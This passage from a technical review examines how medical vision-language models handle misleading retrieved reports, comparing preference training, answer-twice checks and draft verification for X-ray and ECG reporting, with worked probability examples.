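where $x$ is the prompt with its image, $\pi_0$ is the probability that the original model gives an answer, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability after training, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly each change counts. Suppose $\beta=1$ and the original model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the wrong one 70% of the time. If training changes this to 60% and 40%, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.25.

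This training raised accuracy with plain retrieval from 67.4% to 80.1% on MIMIC-CXR, above the 75.8% without retrieval (first table). But the comparison lacks a model trained on the same questions without reports, the sort of control Hou and colleagues used, so some of the gain may come from practice with yes-or-no questions about these collections.

Training only on cases where retrieved reports made the answer worse could also teach a model to ignore them. *MMed-RAG* therefore adds pairs in which the reports corrected a wrong answer. It also adds pairs to discourage copying from the reports. For these, it replaces the image with a noisy, unrelated one but keeps the reports retrieved for the original. If the model still gives the right answer, the answer probably came from the reports, so training makes it less likely with the noisy image and more likely with the real one.

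Xia and colleagues measured copying on the eye images. Among questions that the model got wrong when given only a noisy image, adding the reports produced the right answer 55.1% of the time, and 28.2% after the full system's training. They also report that retrieval turned 43.3% of correct answers into wrong ones before training, and 8.4% afterwards. (Elsewhere the paper describes this second measure as a share of errors, so it is unclear exactly what it counts.)

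Less copying isn't always an improvement, because these pairs penalise a model for relying on a relevant report even when the image is unreadable. The main experiments don't show how the training affects answers about poor-quality scans.

It is also doubtful that each type of pair fixes the fault it was designed for. Used separately, the three types raised the average score on IU-Xray from 69.0 to 80.2, 80.3 and 81.3. These similar gains suggest that much of the benefit comes from training on pairs of any type.

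The evidence on descriptions is thinner. When *RULE*'s training pairs came from image descriptions, accuracy on the eye images was 67.5%, compared with 84.8% when they came from questions. But the test used yes-or-no questions, which favoured training on questions. Both papers scored generated reports only by their overlap with references. On MIMIC-CXR, MMed-RAG's BLEU score rose from 12.1 to 23.3, but its ROUGE-L score fell from 13.1 to 12.3.

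LLaVA-Med is now an old model. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) used rewards for correct answers to train the newer Qwen3.5-4B to rely less on guesses suggested by a question's text. Accuracy rose by 17 to 27 percentage points on four versions of the paper's test, with the largest gain from 34.0% to 60.7%. The test set was small and involved no retrieved text, so the result is only indirect evidence that similar training would help with false exemplars.

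*Enhancing RAG-based Medical VQA with Gated Multimodal Representations* (2026) still compares its retrieval method with both systems from 2024. It labels MMed-RAG's results as retrieval without preference training, but the figures exactly match those of the fully trained system. A reader who trusted the label would credit retrieval with gains that came partly from training.

### Answering again without the text

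A system can also answer twice, once with the retrieved text and once without, and treat a change of answer as a warning. Basavaraj and Chandel tested this on their benchmark of questions about photographs. When the two answers differed, the program followed one of three policies: use the answer from the image alone, keep the more confident answer, or decline to answer. The table shows how the first two policies changed accuracy, in percentage points.

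| Model | False document: image answer | False document: more confident answer | Correct document, heavy blur: image answer | Correct document, heavy blur: more confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | +19 | +11 | −53 | −3 |
| Qwen2-VL | +30 | +20 | −47 | −3 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | +43 | +18 | −48 | −3 |
| LLaVA-Interleave | +44 | +22 | −51 | −9 |

Choosing the image-only answer whenever it disagrees with the answer given with retrieved text is equivalent to never retrieving. This improves accuracy when the documents are false but greatly reduces it when the photograph is unreadable. Keeping the more confident answer improves accuracy less in the first case but reduces it only a little in the second. If half of InternVL3's questions came from each condition, accuracy would be about 76% with no check, 59% with the image-only answer and 80% with the more confident one.

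Declining to answer works well against false documents. When given these, InternVL3 answered 62% of the questions and got 82% of those right. Its correct answers fell only from 54% of all questions without the check to about 51%, while its wrong answers fell from 46% to about 11%. The same policy withheld many correct answers when the image was heavily blurred and the document was correct. InternVL3 answered only 46% of the questions, so its correct answers fell from 97% of all questions to about 44%.

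The benchmark already included every question without documents, so the check needed no extra runs, but a working system would have to run the model a second time. The check would also miss any error that the model makes both with and without documents.

Descriptions are harder to compare than short answers because two descriptions can mention different things without contradicting each other. In Idoko and colleagues' experiment, the exemplars added both real and false findings. A comparison would flag both as changes, so someone would still have to check them against the X-ray.

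### What to check a draft against

Two systems for electrocardiograms check their drafts automatically, but against different things. Khatibi, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-ECG*, compare the draft with retrieved medical facts. Their program first converts the trace into a set of numerical factors and estimates the likely diagnoses. It retrieves facts related to these, and a language model drafts an explanation. The program then computes a risk score:

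$$\text{risk}=1-\frac{\text{retrieved facts that match something in the draft}}{\text{all retrieved facts}}$$

If the score is above 0.5, the program requests a new draft using a prompt that keeps the retrieved facts but leaves out the factors derived from the trace.

Suppose the program retrieves four facts and only one applies to the patient. A careful draft that uses only that one scores 0.75, so the program rejects it. A draft that repeats all four facts scores 0, even if it also invents a finding. The score therefore measures how much of the retrieved text the draft omits, which is weak evidence of whether the trace supports the draft.

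Adding this check reduced the reported hallucination rate with GPT-4 from 0.08 to 0.05. But that rate, like the check, compares the text with the retrieved facts, so a step that makes the model follow those facts would tend to lower it whether or not they are right. F1 on questions with expert-validated answers also rose, from 0.79 to 0.83, so the check may well help when the retrieved facts are right. Khatibi and colleagues propose adding checks that measure the waveform directly.

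*ATRIA* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that already works from such measurements. Software measures the trace, and models in clinical use look for several heart conditions. One language-model component drafts the report, and another checks each statement against these results. In one demonstration, the checking component flagged advice about repeated troponin tests, which are blood tests for heart damage, because the patient's data contained no troponin result. The advice was ordinary guideline material, much like what a program might retrieve.

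Suppose a retrieved report gives a QRS duration of 130 milliseconds, but the duration in this patient's trace is 96 milliseconds. A draft that copies "130" agrees with the retrieved text, so CARE-ECG's check counts it as a match. Comparing the draft with the trace would reveal the contradiction. A check can expose a false claim only by comparing it with something independent of that claim, and here only the signal is independent. SYNAPSE's graph filter has the same weakness as CARE-ECG's check because it compares decoded words only with one another.

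ATRIA's reviewer can't catch a wrong measurement, because it treats the measurements as correct. The system can also retrieve passages from medical literature to support a statement, and it puts them in the same store the reviewer consults. If the reviewer accepted such a passage as support for a claim about the patient, it would lose its advantage. In another example, the draft called a measurement of 444 milliseconds borderline while giving cut-offs of 450 and 460. The reviewer noted that the cut-offs weren't in the patient's data, but its published comment doesn't mention that 444 is below both. Hong and colleagues present four demonstration cases and don't measure how often the reviewer is right, so the argument for ATRIA rests on its design.

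### How reliable is each source?

An ideal observer would settle a disagreement between the signal and the text by how reliable each of them is in that case. Suppose there are two possible answers, the model's reading of the signal is right with probability $p_S$, the text is right with probability $p_T$, and their errors are independent. If they disagree, the probability that the signal reading is right is

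$$\frac{p_S(1-p_T)}{p_S(1-p_T)+p_T(1-p_S)}$$

Suppose the model reads a clear image correctly with probability $p_S=0.9$, and the retrieved text is independently correct with probability $p_T=0.7$. If they disagree and exactly one is right, the probability that it is the model's reading is 79%, so the model should keep that reading. If blur lowers $p_S$ to 0.55, the probability falls to 34%, and the model should follow the same text instead.

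Most of these remedies estimate only one of the two probabilities, or neither. A similarity threshold gives a rough estimate of whether the text is right but ignores the quality of the image. Visual contrastive decoding favours the image without checking whether the text is right. Keeping the more confident answer compares the two sources, which is probably why it lost so little in either condition, but it relies on confidence scores that are often wrong.

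For X-rays, researchers could estimate both probabilities from past errors, separately for each finding. In AR-RRG, about 69% of the effusions that the vote added were correct, compared with 25% of the consolidations, so the vote should count for more with effusions. The detector's precision also varied, from 69.1 for an enlarged heart to 2.2 for lung opacities. These averages are a reasonable starting point, but they can't show whether a particular patient's X-ray is blurred or their neighbours are misleading, so a program would also need to assess the image and the retrieved reports in each case.
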